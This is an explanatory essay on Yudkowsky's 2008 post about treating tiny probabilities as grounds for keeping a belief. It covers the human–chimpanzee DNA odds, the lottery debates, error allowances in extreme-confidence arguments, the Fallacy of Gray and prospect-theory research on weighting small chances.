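# "But There's Still a Chance, Right?": When a Tiny Probability Should Count

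## The conversation about evolution and the essay it led to

*But There's Still a Chance, Right?* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published it on 6 January 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment. The essay describes one way people hold on to a belief after the evidence has gone against it. They accept that the belief is very improbable but keep it because improbable things are still possible. Yudkowsky uses a conversation he once had to show why he thinks this is a mistake.

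The essay belongs to the Sequences, a series of Yudkowsky's blog posts that later became the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It is chapter 50, in the second volume, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, which deals with confirmation bias and motivated thinking. The volume opens with a group of eleven essays called *Overly Convenient Excuses*. This one is fifth, after two posts about lotteries and just before *The Fallacy of Gray*, which is about people who treat all uncertain things as equally uncertain. A note at the start of the group calls its questions "as probabilistically clearcut as questions get". That helps explain why the example is so lopsided, since a person who has overwhelming evidence and no time pressure can't blame a wrong answer on the difficulty of the question.

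### The exchange

The man had mentioned in passing that he did not believe in evolution. Yudkowsky told him that doubt might have been reasonable when Darwin first proposed the theory, but that people can now read the genes, and that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA. The man said the DNA might be "just similar by coincidence". Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like 2^750,000,000 to one, and the man answered, "But there's still a chance, right?"

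The same joke appears in the 1994 film *Dumb and Dumber*, when Mary tells Lloyd that his chances with her are about one in a million and he replies, "So you're telling me there's a chance."

A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Because it measures a degree of belief, even something that has already either happened or not can have a probability, such as two species coming to resemble each other by accident. Odds express the same information as the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. If the odds for a claim are 1 to 999, or 999 to 1 against, its probability is 0.001. When a claim is very unlikely, the odds for it nearly equal its probability, so odds of 2^750,000,000 to one against amount to a probability of about one divided by 2^750,000,000.

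That number has about 226 million digits. It is roughly the odds against a fair coin landing heads 750 million times in a row. At one toss a second, that many tosses would take almost twenty-four years.

Yudkowsky admitted that he did not remember where the figure came from, though he thought its general scale was probably right. He also admitted that he had ignored calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives many claims a 90% probability, about nine in ten of them are true. Yudkowsky wrote that people who have calculated odds as long as his have surely been wrong more often than those odds imply. He still found the reply funny. He could not remember what he said next, but guessed that it was "probably something like 'No'".

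Coincidence was an odd explanation for a doubter of evolution to fall back on. In *Seq Rerun: But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, a later LessWrong thread for people rereading the old posts, one commenter pointed out that an engineer designing many animals would reuse parts, so chimpanzees and humans would share much of their DNA under a designer too. Another replied that a designer could borrow from any animal, and so could use the ostrich's foot for running on the savanna instead of reshaping a chimpanzee's. Living things share their parts along the branches of a family tree, as we would expect if they had common ancestors. The long odds in the conversation count only against coincidence, and the argument about the tree is needed to count against design. But the man had proposed coincidence, and his reply defended it.

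### Numbers too small to feel

Yudkowsky's first thought about the reply was that people sort chances into two bins, one for "no chance" and one for tiny chances that still deserve some attention. This scheme has no bin for a chance that is above zero but too small to be worth a thought, so one in 2^750,000,000 goes in the same bin as one in a hundred.

Yudkowsky's explanation for the missing bin was that people have to work out a chance to discover that it is too small to think about, and by then they are already thinking about it. The result is written in a few symbols, as easy to read as any other number. Words and symbols can describe a quantity that small, but no feeling is weak enough to match it, because below some strength people feel nothing at all. So they react to the symbols, and the chance feels like something to keep an eye on. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, which the rerun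 thread reprints, compares such a chance to a single grain of sand on a beach seen from a hundred metres away. Yudkowsky offered his explanation as a diagnosis and cited no experiments to support it.

His everyday example was lottery tickets, which he wrote that people buy because no one can feel how small such a probability is. The Boston Fed's *The Scratch Ticket and the Numbers Game* gives the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot as one in 292.2 million. Suppose, for illustration, that all chances below about one in a few thousand feel the same to a buyer. The jackpot then feels tens of thousands of times more likely than it is, and the buyer pays according to that feeling. The chance of winning any prize is about one in 25, so regular players win occasionally, which is unlikely to help them feel how remote the jackpot is.

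### The lottery debate of 2007

The idea came out of an argument on Overcoming Bias nine months earlier. On 13 April 2007 Yudkowsky published two posts against lotteries. In the first, *Lotteries: A Waste of Hope*, he complained that dreams of a jackpot displace hopes a person can act on, such as going to technical school or getting a promotion. Readers objected that a ticket is a cheap way to buy a fantasy. One wrote that there is "a big difference between zero chance of becoming wealthy, and epsilon", and that a ticket lets the dream of riches "bridge that gap".

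In the second post, *New Improved Lottery* (2007), Yudkowsky answered that the difference between no chance and an epsilon chance is itself only of the order of epsilon. Mathematicians use epsilon for a positive quantity as small as one likes, and he invited anyone who doubted him to let it equal one over a googolplex. A googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros. A ticket with one chance in a googolplex has a chance above zero, but nobody would think that buying it had improved their prospects. A real ticket's worth as a chance of money must therefore come from the size of the chance, not from its merely being above zero. One commenter added that somebody will someday lose a winning ticket and you might find it, so you can have a chance above zero without spending anything.

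Yudkowsky shortened this exchange when he returned to it in the 2008 essay. The commenter now says only that there is a big difference between a zero chance of winning and an epsilon chance, and the sentence about the dream is gone. This makes the commenter easier to refute. The remark is wrong about probabilities, as the googolplex example shows, but it may well be true about daydreams, because a person can find it easy to imagine spending the jackpot with a ticket in hand and hard without one, whatever the odds.

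The text on Read the Sequences, a website that hosts the collected essays, includes the full exchange. The current text on LessWrong, the forum that now houses the old posts, has only a remark that the habit is visible in the lottery debate. Yudkowsky's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released a substantially revised edition of the book in 2018 (MIRI, *Announcing a New Edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"*, 2018), and the cut may date from then.

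Yudkowsky made a separate argument about the daydream, in the form of satire. If lotteries sell hope, he wrote, they should sell more of it. His improved lottery would charge a single dollar and pay out at a random moment, on average once every five years, timed by radioactive decay. Buyers would get years of hope instead of a few days, because the phone might ring at any minute. An employee with a dull task could stare at the phone instead, and a shopper could fill a cart with expensive things and put them back if no call came. This would obviously be bad for people, and Yudkowsky wanted readers to conclude that an ordinary ticket does the same kind of harm to a lesser degree.

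A commenter replied that a pinch of salt improves a bowl of soup, even though a tablespoon ruins it. Ten minutes of pleasant hope for a dollar a week, he or she argued, might be as good a use of time and money as anything else in someone's leisure budget, and might replace beer or fries rather than plans for a promotion. This seems right as far as it goes, because the satire shows that a life spent in anticipation would be a poor one, and most ticket buyers do not live like that. Another commenter held British Premium Bonds, which are government savings bonds that pay prizes in a regular draw and are fairly close to Yudkowsky's invention. He did not think that most of his fellow holders spent their days in blissful anticipation.

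Other writers have defended the ticket in the same way. In *A Defense of Lotteries* (2010), a blogger argued that the whole benefit comes between buying the ticket and learning the result, when the buyer can imagine winning. On that view, a ticket can be a rational purchase even though it loses money on average. North Coast Journal's *What Are the Odds* quotes Jack Murtagh of *Scientific American* as saying that players are buying "permission to fantasize for a couple of days". In Cleveland Clinic's *Why We Love to Dream About Winning the Lottery* (2025), the psychologist Susan Albers described the daydream as low-cost entertainment and a short escape from daily stress.

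None of this quite answers Yudkowsky's claim, which was about how the chance feels. The pleasure may be real and still depend on the buyer's failure to feel the odds. Some buyers would probably enjoy the daydream even if one in 292.2 million felt as small as it is, just as people enjoy films about lives they know they will never lead. Those buyers are making no mistake about probability, but buyers who think of the ticket as a way out of poverty are. A reply in *On Dollars, Utility, and Crack Cocaine*, another LessWrong discussion of lotteries, goes further and says that anyone who thinks the chance is worth talking about has already fallen for the fallacy. The writer adds that nobody in ordinary conversation is calibrated well enough to claim a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being wrong, so the sensible thing to tell a buyer is "You WILL NOT win". Yudkowsky half remembers giving the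 same sort of answer, "No", to the man who doubted evolution.

### Arguments one may ignore

A lottery player can give a tiny chance too much attention without believing anything false. The man in the conversation had a belief to protect, but Yudkowsky was more interested in the rule the man seemed to be following. Under that rule, a person must give up a belief if an argument puts its probability at zero, but not if the argument puts it at one in a googol. The second argument leaves a very slight uncertainty, and the man felt free to set an uncertain argument aside.

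Yudkowsky granted that nobody should go to jail for "illegal reasoning", but he asked why someone willing to ignore an argument that leaves his belief one chance in a googol should not also ignore an argument that leaves it none. He is disregarding the evidence in both cases, and it is hard to see why disregarding certain evidence should be so much worse. The one-in-a-googol argument justifies only one-googolth of a belief, but the man wanted to keep his whole belief.

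The essay ends by applying this to the reader's own reasoning. Yudkowsky said that he had often learned from other people's blatant errors by looking for the same error in subtler cases. Few people will ever have to defend a belief against odds of a googol to one, but they will often meet a probability like 0.9. He argued that if wanting to ignore a probability of one in a googol is no excuse for doing so, the same is true of a probability of 0.9. Someone whose evidence supports a claim at 0.9 should hold it at about 0.9, without dismissing it because of the remaining 0.1 or treating it as certain because they would like it to be true. In *Rationality: An Introduction*, which introduces the book, Rob Bensinger holds more generally that there is always a correct amount of confidence to have in a statement, whether or not anyone has a conclusive proof.

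Yudkowsky told his readers to watch for the thought "But you can't prove me wrong" in themselves. It makes the same mistake as the reply about evolution but sounds more respectable. The speaker concedes that the evidence is against him but asks for a proof before he changes his mind, as though he were free to ignore anything weaker. Yudkowsky answered this as he had answered the man in the conversation about chimpanzee DNA, by arguing that a person who ignores a probabilistic argument because he wants to has no reason left to respect a proof.

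## Working out how small the chance is

Yudkowsky could not remember where he got 2^750,000,000, but the calculation is easy to redo. A human genome is a string of about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters. Suppose the human and chimpanzee genomes were both random, with every letter picked independently and all four equally likely. Each site would then have a one in four chance of matching, so the two genomes would agree at about 25% of their sites, and 98% agreement would be extremely unlikely.

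### The sum for DNA

It helps to count improbability in bits, where one bit is the improbability of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin. A match at one site has a chance of one in four and so costs two bits. If every site had to match, the cost would be two bits per site. A 98% match is slightly cheaper, because the mismatches can fall anywhere. For long strings the cost per site comes very close to

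q log₂(q / 0.25) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / 0.75)

where q is the share of sites that match. With q at 0.98 this comes to about 1.83 bits. Three billion sites cost about 5.5 billion bits, so the odds against coincidence are roughly 2^5.5 billion to one.

Yudkowsky's exponent was therefore about seven times too small. Two bits for each of three billion letters makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, and someone may have mistaken the bytes for bits, though this is only a guess.

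Yudkowsky's essay also mentioned that the 98% estimate had since come down to 95%, and that the new figure might cover only the known genes. At 95%, the improbability of a chance match is 1.63 bits per site, or 4.9 billion bits for the whole genome. The parts of genes that code for proteins make up very roughly 1% of the genome, or about 30 million letters. For those parts alone, the improbability is about 55 million bits at 98% and 49 million at 95%. Yudkowsky was right to worry about this case, since 49 million is about a fifteenth of the exponent he gave, but the odds against a chance match would still be a number with almost fifteen million digits.

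Geneticists now have much better data. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly gapless genomes for six ape species, including the chimpanzee. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either fails to line up with another ape's or does not line up one-to-one. That range covers comparisons among all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees. These alignment gaps affect five to fifteen times as much DNA as single-letter changes do, partly because repetitive stretches are hard to align.

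The old 98% figure still holds for the DNA that aligns. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for aligning genomes, reports 98.07% identity between human and chimpanzee over 2.782 billion letters. The original chimpanzee genome paper of 2005 found a difference of only 1.23%, but over 2.4 billion letters and with different methods. Even if we test the argument as harshly as possible by counting 27.3% of the genome as no evidence, the remainder, matching at 98%, still provides about four billion bits of evidence against a chance match.

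Alignment software searches for the place where each stretch fits best, which makes a chance match a little less improbable. Choosing the best of three billion starting places subtracts about 32 bits per stretch, but a 98% match over a thousand letters has an improbability of more than 1,800 bits. Real genomes also use the four letters unevenly and repeat themselves. This lowers the total further, but the chance of coincidence is still far smaller than any ordinary probability.

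### Coincidence compared with what

One reader of the essay objected that improbability alone does not refute a hypothesis. He posted a random-looking 100-digit number, pointed out that the chance of generating that exact number was one in a googol, and asked whether anyone wanted to conclude that chance had not produced it. He argued that to refute a hypothesis, Yudkowsky also had to name another one that made the evidence more probable and was not itself wildly improbable to begin with. The reader granted that this was easy to do in the case of evolution.

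His logic is right, and Bayes' theorem lets us calculate with it. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Another reader's puzzle gives an example. A man in the street is holding a red marble and a bag labelled as containing one red marble and nineteen blue ones. If he drew blind, he had a one in twenty chance of getting the red one. That doesn't mean there is a one in twenty chance that he drew blind. If he looked first and wanted the red one, he was certain to get it, so the likelihood ratio is twenty to one in favour of looking. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the odds at twenty to one that he looked, while someone who first thought a blind draw 99 times as likely should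 still favour it by about five to one.

Chance is the only serious explanation for the 100-digit number. The hypothesis that somebody had that exact number in mind beforehand picks out one number from a googol, so it starts out about as improbable as the evidence it is meant to explain. If the digits had been the first hundred of pi, copying would have been an obvious explanation, and we would have rejected chance at once. A reader who answered the puzzle noted that a second generator printing the same hundred digits would be almost incontrovertible evidence of something besides chance. The two genomes are a similar case, because what is surprising is that they match.

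Common descent easily explains the agreement. On that hypothesis, humans and chimpanzees inherited the same DNA and have been copying it, with errors, since their lineages split, which Yoo and colleagues date to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Suppose, in favor of coincidence, that the chance of so close a match under common descent was only one in a million, and that coincidence was initially a trillion times more likely than descent. Together, these assumptions subtract about 60 bits from a total of 5.5 billion.

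Several readers said that the creationists they argue with propose design, not coincidence. The calculation is useless against a designer who reuses parts, because the likelihood ratio is near one. The case for evolution then has to rest on the family tree. In *Seq Rerun But Theres Still a Chance Right*, one commenter objected that cars are designed and still form something like a tree, with related models grouped under each manufacturer's platforms. Another replied that engines, frames and tires are combined differently across cars, which spoils the tree. The first commenter also suggested that nobody knows what an omnipotent designer wants, so no pattern counts against one. But a hypothesis that fits every pattern equally well has to spread its probability over all of them, so it assigns very little to the pattern biologists find.

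Another reader rewrote the original conversation with the roles reversed. In this version, a man says he believes in evolution. When told that cells are hideously complex, he suggests that their features arose by coincidence, and gets the same 2^750,000,000 in reply. The parody is a fair warning about the form of the argument, but it fails as an argument against evolution because the huge number counts against coincidence, and biologists credit natural selection, which is not coincidence.

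### When the argument may be wrong

All of this assumes that the reasoning is sound. The figure an argument yields on that assumption is its inside probability, and the overall probability is what is left after allowing for the argument being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, connected the two with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

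Here X is the event, A is the claim that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". P(X|A) is the inside probability and P(X) is the overall one.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻⁵ to the overall probability, and the possibility that the report is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹. The total is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the report's figure even further would barely change the total.

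The least certain input is the chance of disaster if the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for both this and the chance of a flaw, and got an overall chance of disaster of just over one in a million. Nobody has good data on the first input, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

We have better evidence on how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cited a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a lower bound on serious flaws, since a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff miscalculate about 1–2% of drug doses, even though a life may depend on the answer. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors,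 and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Many of these errors are harmless, and most of the samples come from fields far from physics or the genetics of apes, so they only weakly support any particular rate. They are still good evidence that the chance of a flaw is far above one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues also divided an argument into its theory, its model of the case at hand and its calculations, because checking one of these does not check the others. The mathematician Richard Hamming learned this at Los Alamos during the Second World War, when a colleague asked him to check some arithmetic on whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* recounts that Hamming checked the arithmetic but not the physics, and soon worried about his part in risking all known life. It also quotes Toby Ord, who later said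 that physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations in one summer at Berkeley and got one of them wrong.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay wondered whether allowing for error made sense, since the calculation that includes the allowance could also be wrong. Yudkowsky answered that if you don't know which direction you are wrong in, the error cancels out. He has a point for middling probabilities, but when an argument gives a figure very near zero, almost any correction raises it because there is so little room below. The allowance matters little when the inside probability is already substantial, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

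In 2010 the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the same case to readers of LessWrong in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the race, he argued, should put the chance significantly lower. Political scientists get confused and programmers write bugs far more often than one time in a billion, so most of the incumbent's chance of losing comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Alexander treated a creationist's figure of one in 10^4,478,296 the same way, because a mistake in such a calculation is far more likely than the result, even if one can't find the mistake.

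Another of his examples was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traced how the arguments for its safety changed:

- In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
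- In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that this one might, under certain assumptions.
- In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, concluded that any such black holes would quickly evaporate.
- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation called it into question.
- In 2008, a new paper relied mainly on astrophysics, including observations of white dwarf stars.

Johnson concluded that when the computed chance of disaster is very small, the chance of an error in the computation is much larger. Such an error caused one of the collider's magnet units to explode in a 2007 test. The designers had missed a simple balance of forces, and so had four engineering reviews.

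A failed safety argument leaves less reason to be confident that the collider is safe, but it isn't evidence that the collider will produce a black hole. A second argument can restore some of that confidence if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, because the chance that both are wrong is smaller than the chance that either one alone is wrong.

### A floor of one in a billion

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, someone using the name Toby proposed, as a practical rule, never giving a factual claim a probability below one in a billion. He wrote that even a five-line logical proof has at least that much chance of containing a mistake, even if it is only a copying error.

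This can't be right as a general rule. If a trillion mutually exclusive possibilities each had a probability of at least one in a billion, their probabilities would add up to at least a thousand, and probabilities can't add up to more than one. Lotteries are an everyday example, and *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes an exception for them. Someone who said of each of the 292.2 million Powerball combinations that it will not win the next draw would be wrong once. Toby himself thought he could be more confident than his rule allowed that the universe does not contain precisely 123,456,678,901,234,567,890 particles. He stood by the rule as advice for claims that people actually argue about, and it seems sensible there.

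Used carelessly, the advice can push estimates too high. One LessWrong writer complained that general talk of overconfidence had pressured him into retreating from a probability of 0.001 in a murder case he had studied in detail. He still thought the figure reasonable. Giving a small probability is not in itself overconfident, and how much to allow for error depends on the argument and on who has checked it.

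### Why the answer is never zero

Yudkowsky discussed extreme confidence in two more essays that same month. In *Infinite Certainty* he argued that to be 99.99% sure of something is to claim that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thought "2 + 2 = 4" might reach that level but doubted that "53 is a prime number" would. A blog post with the same title (de Blanc, 2008) describes a 2006 online chat in which a man willing to bet that he could recognise primes kept going until he got one wrong. Some readers found 53 a poor example, because one need only check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, and a short, well-tested program could be more reliable still. They may well be right about 53, but extra checking only brings confidence closer to 100% without reaching it.

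In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky explained why adding nines to a probability never makes it certain. Certainty looks close on the probability scale, where 0.99999 is only 0.00001 short of 1. Log odds can be measured in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9999 is about 40 decibels, and 0.99999 is about 50. Evidence adds on this scale. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 starts at about −40 decibels, and evidence a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20, bringing it to about −20, or a probability of about 0.01. Certainty is infinitely far up the scale and impossibility infinitely far down, so reaching either would take infinitely strong evidence. Even the DNA sum, taken at face value, puts coincidence a finite distance down, at about −16.5 billion decibels.

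Yudkowsky proposed no longer counting 0 and 1 as probabilities, and admitted that this would upset probability theorists, who rely on the probabilities of all the possibilities adding up to exactly 1. One can keep their mathematics and still follow his advice not to assign 0 or 1 to a belief. In Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who gives a claim no chance at all.

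### What the man in the story gains

The man who doubted evolution could therefore have given a better reply, which is that nobody can justify odds of 2^750,000,000 to one about anything in biology, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than those odds allow. Yudkowsky concedes this in his remark about calibration.

This would not have made coincidence much more likely. Toby's suggestion that the probability of coincidence is about equal to the probability that the scientific assumptions are false leaves out a factor in the formula: the chance of coincidence if they are false. Most imaginable mistakes in the DNA calculation would only change the exponent. If the true match were 80% rather than 98%, the exponent would still be about 2.9 billion. If the sequence data were worthless, there would be no known match to explain. Suppose, as a guess, that there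 is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and, given a flaw, a one in a million chance that the similarity is an accident. The overall probability is then about one in a billion, or roughly 2⁻³⁰. The exponent has fallen from 5.5 billion to 30, but the man still has almost nothing to support his belief.

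## Deciding whether a small chance lets you keep the belief

The man who doubted evolution took any chance above zero as permission to keep his belief. Evolution also has a probability above zero, so the same rule would let him believe in evolution too, and a rule that allows both a claim and its denial gives him no reason to pick either. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested answering him with the same reasoning, that there is still a chance for everything, so perhaps wishing very hard will cure everybody's cancer.

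### The Fallacy of Gray

Yudkowsky generalised the man's mistake in his next essay, *The Fallacy of Gray*. It opens with an exchange from *David's Sling*, a 1988 novel by Marc Stiegler. The Sophisticate says that nobody does pure good or pure bad and everything is gray, so no one is better than anyone else. The Zetet answers that the Sophisticate has concluded "that all grays are the same shade", and that he mocks people who see two colors while seeing only one himself.

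Yudkowsky called this mistake the Fallacy of Gray and applied it to probability. He compared the claim that the Moon is green cheese with the claim that the Sun is mainly hydrogen and helium. Both are uncertain in that neither has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but the first is almost certainly false and the second almost certainly true, so they are very far apart in log odds.

He made the same point about people. It would be absurd to say only that Gandhi and Stalin were both imperfect. Many bloggers had responded to Overcoming Bias by saying that no one can completely eliminate bias, as if that settled whether to try. Yudkowsky replied that what he cannot eliminate "may be well worth reducing". He credited the idea to a passage in Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a character observes that every society imposes some of its values on the people it raises, but some try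 to do this as much as possible and others as little as possible.

His example from academic life was a 2007 exchange between two economists. Robin Hanson said that he tried to apply economic theory straightforwardly, giving it at least 75% of the weight against his own intuitions. Tyler Cowen answered that there is no such thing, because people always apply theories through personal and cultural filters. Yudkowsky accepted that the filters exist but thought that a person can try to reduce their effect, and that the result may then deserve to be called straightforward. This is a little hard on Cowen. He was right if "straightforwardly" means without any filter, and the words Yudkowsky quoted stop short of saying that Hanson's judgments are as personal as everyone else's. (In 2023 Scott Alexander accused Cowen of a related mistake about AI, which he named the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.)

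The remark "Science is based on faith too" works in a similar way. Someone who expects to see the Moon in its usual place tomorrow is not certain of it, and neither is someone who expects an invisible dragon to cure his daughter's cancer. But astronomers have repeatedly predicted the Moon's position with great precision, whereas the dragon would have to break the order that everyone has observed so far. Calling both expectations faith hides that difference. Yudkowsky also found it odd that people who think well of faith use the word as an accusation.

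A reader of the essay cited Isaac Asimov's *The Relativity of Wrong*, in which Asimov wrote that people who thought the Earth was flat were wrong, and so were people who thought it was a sphere, but that anyone who thinks the two equally wrong is more wrong than both groups together. The Earth's diameter is only about a third of one percent greater at the equator than from pole to pole, so a sphere is a very good approximation. A flat disc is useless for planning a long voyage.

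Another reader warned that it is also a fallacy to assume that a single scale from dark to light can describe everything. For example, Mercator and Peters maps both distort the Earth, and which is better depends on what the map is for. The warning is fair for people and maps, which can be bad in several ways at once, though we can still see that Stalin was worse than Gandhi without ranking everyone. It applies less to the example of the Moon and the Sun, because the probability of a claim is a single number.

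### Two bad inferences

Yudkowsky saw the man's reply as a case of the Fallacy of Gray. LessWrong's *Fallacy of Gray*, a wiki entry that links the two essays, classifies it the same way. Its example is someone who hears that the chance of winning a lottery is one in a million and says, "There's still a chance, right?" The man's mistake and the Fallacy of Gray are closely related, but they are different inferences. The man reasoned that he could believe his claim because its probability was above zero, whereas the Sophisticate reasons that two claims are on a par because neither is certain.

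Both inferences reduce probability to three values: impossible, uncertain and certain. Almost nothing people argue about is strictly impossible or certain, so nearly every claim counts as uncertain, however likely or unlikely it is.

A die roll is a counterexample to the second inference. "It will land on six" and "it will not land on six" are both uncertain. If that made them equally likely, each would have a probability of one half. The same reasoning would give one half to each of the other faces, and the six probabilities would add up to three instead of one.

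People also use the two inferences differently, the first to protect their own beliefs and the second usually to attack someone else's. For example, a person who can't defend a remedy may point out that medical trials are fallible too. According to LessWrong, the second can also defend something from criticism, as when a person who hears X condemned replies that X is merely so-so, like everything else. Someone can easily combine the two inferences by saying first that evolution isn't certain either, and then that his own view still has a chance.

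### Asking what is wrong with the claim

Yudkowsky's essay contains a useful test for objections of this kind. He did not object to critics who say a claim is weaker than it looks because of particular problems, but he was suspicious of those who call it imperfect without identifying a single flaw.

The test works because "that isn't certain" is true of a claim with a probability of 0.6 and also of one with a probability of 0.999999, so hearing it should not change anyone's estimate. A specific objection can change an estimate, such as the objection that a large part of the ape genomes does not align. That is a reason to redo the DNA calculation, and redoing it shows that the objection matters very little.

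One of the essay's readers defended the remark about faith. Used properly, he wrote, it casts doubt on particular conclusions that scientists take for granted and cannot test, such as that nothing exists except matter. This objection concerned a specific claim, and the debate turned to the evidence for it. Another reader replied that it is easy to imagine observations that would strongly favor an immaterial spirit, and that their absence is evidence too.

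A critic may have good reason to distrust an argument without being able to find its flaw, so a critic should fail the test only if they offer neither a specific flaw nor an error rate. Someone who says that about one in a hundred published calculations of this type contains a serious error has given a rate that anyone can put into the formula for overall probability.

### Small chances on paper

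Yudkowsky thought the man replied as he did partly because people can't feel how small a very small probability is. Psychologists have measured how people respond to small chances, but never to one as small as the one the two men were discussing.

The best-known measurements come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Twenty-five graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford each spent three one-hour sessions at a computer, choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. By narrowing the sure amounts, the researchers found the sum that each student thought was as good as each gamble. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, though it pays $2 on average, and a 99% chance of $200 at $188, though it pays $198 on average.

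Tversky and Kahneman described these choices with a weighting function, which replaces each probability p with the weight it seems to carry in a decision. For gains it is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets about 91%. For losses the exponent was 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%. The students therefore tended to gamble on small chances of a gain and to pay to avoid small chances of a loss, and they did the opposite when the chances were large. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of this pattern.

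The students knew the probabilities because the computer displayed them. The weights describe their choices rather than their beliefs, so the experiment does not show that people mistake a 1% chance for a 5.5% chance. It also provides little evidence about extreme odds. Tversky and Kahneman endorsed the fit only between 5% and 95%, and wrote that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". If we apply the function beyond that range anyway, a chance of one in 2^750,000,000 gets a weight of about one in 2^457,500,000. That weight is enormously larger than the chance but still far too small to matter, so the function can't explain why the man thought his chance worth mentioning.

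Later results are mixed. In *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice* (2019), most participants avoided gambles with a small chance of a gain and took gambles with a small chance of a loss, the reverse of the 1992 pattern. The extra weight on small chances held up only at 1%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in the 2019 experiment "small" included chances up to 25%, while Tversky and Kahneman had stopped at 10%.

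Another group of experiments comes closer to Yudkowsky's claim. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge how safe the plant was. According to *Probability Neglect*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), the average insurance premium that people in these experiments would pay was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. It was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

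Each person in that study saw only one of the risks. Someone who reads "1 in 1,000,000" and has nothing to compare it with may have no idea what to pay, just as most people couldn't say whether $30,000 is a lot for a kilometre of undersea cable. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people can judge differences among low probabilities if they get enough context, such as familiar accidents shown on the same scale.

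Even when people see several risks at once, they may not fully account for differences in size. Sunstein describes a survey in which more than 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its size varied a good deal. In another survey, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is three times as large. The payments were hypothetical, and people may be more careful when they spend their own money.

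All this supports Yudkowsky's view that people have little feeling for the size of a tiny chance. But the evidence goes against his other claim, that people have no mental bin for chances that are above zero but too small to bother with. Sunstein cites insurance experiments in which people treated risks below some threshold as if they were zero and would pay little or nothing to insure against them, but would pay far more than the average loss to insure against risks above it. In another study, people heard that the chance of being killed on a car trip was 0.00000025, or one in four million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

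Many people do dismiss small chances, and the question is which ones. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* that many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability of loss was ambiguous, making it a thousand times greater had almost no effect on what people would pay, and their worry affected this much more than their estimate of the probability did. Perhaps wanting to keep a belief has the same effect as worry and makes people attend to a chance they would otherwise dismiss, though none of these experiments tested that.

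### Rare events that people live through

People who learn about a rare event from experience often give it too little weight. Suppose people can choose between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. According to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023), most people take the gamble if they read a description of the options, but most prefer the certain £1 if they learn by trying each option repeatedly and seeing what it pays.

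Small samples explain part of this. Someone who tries a gamble twenty times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 1% of the time. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) reports a new experiment in which people again chose as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did, though the effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme.

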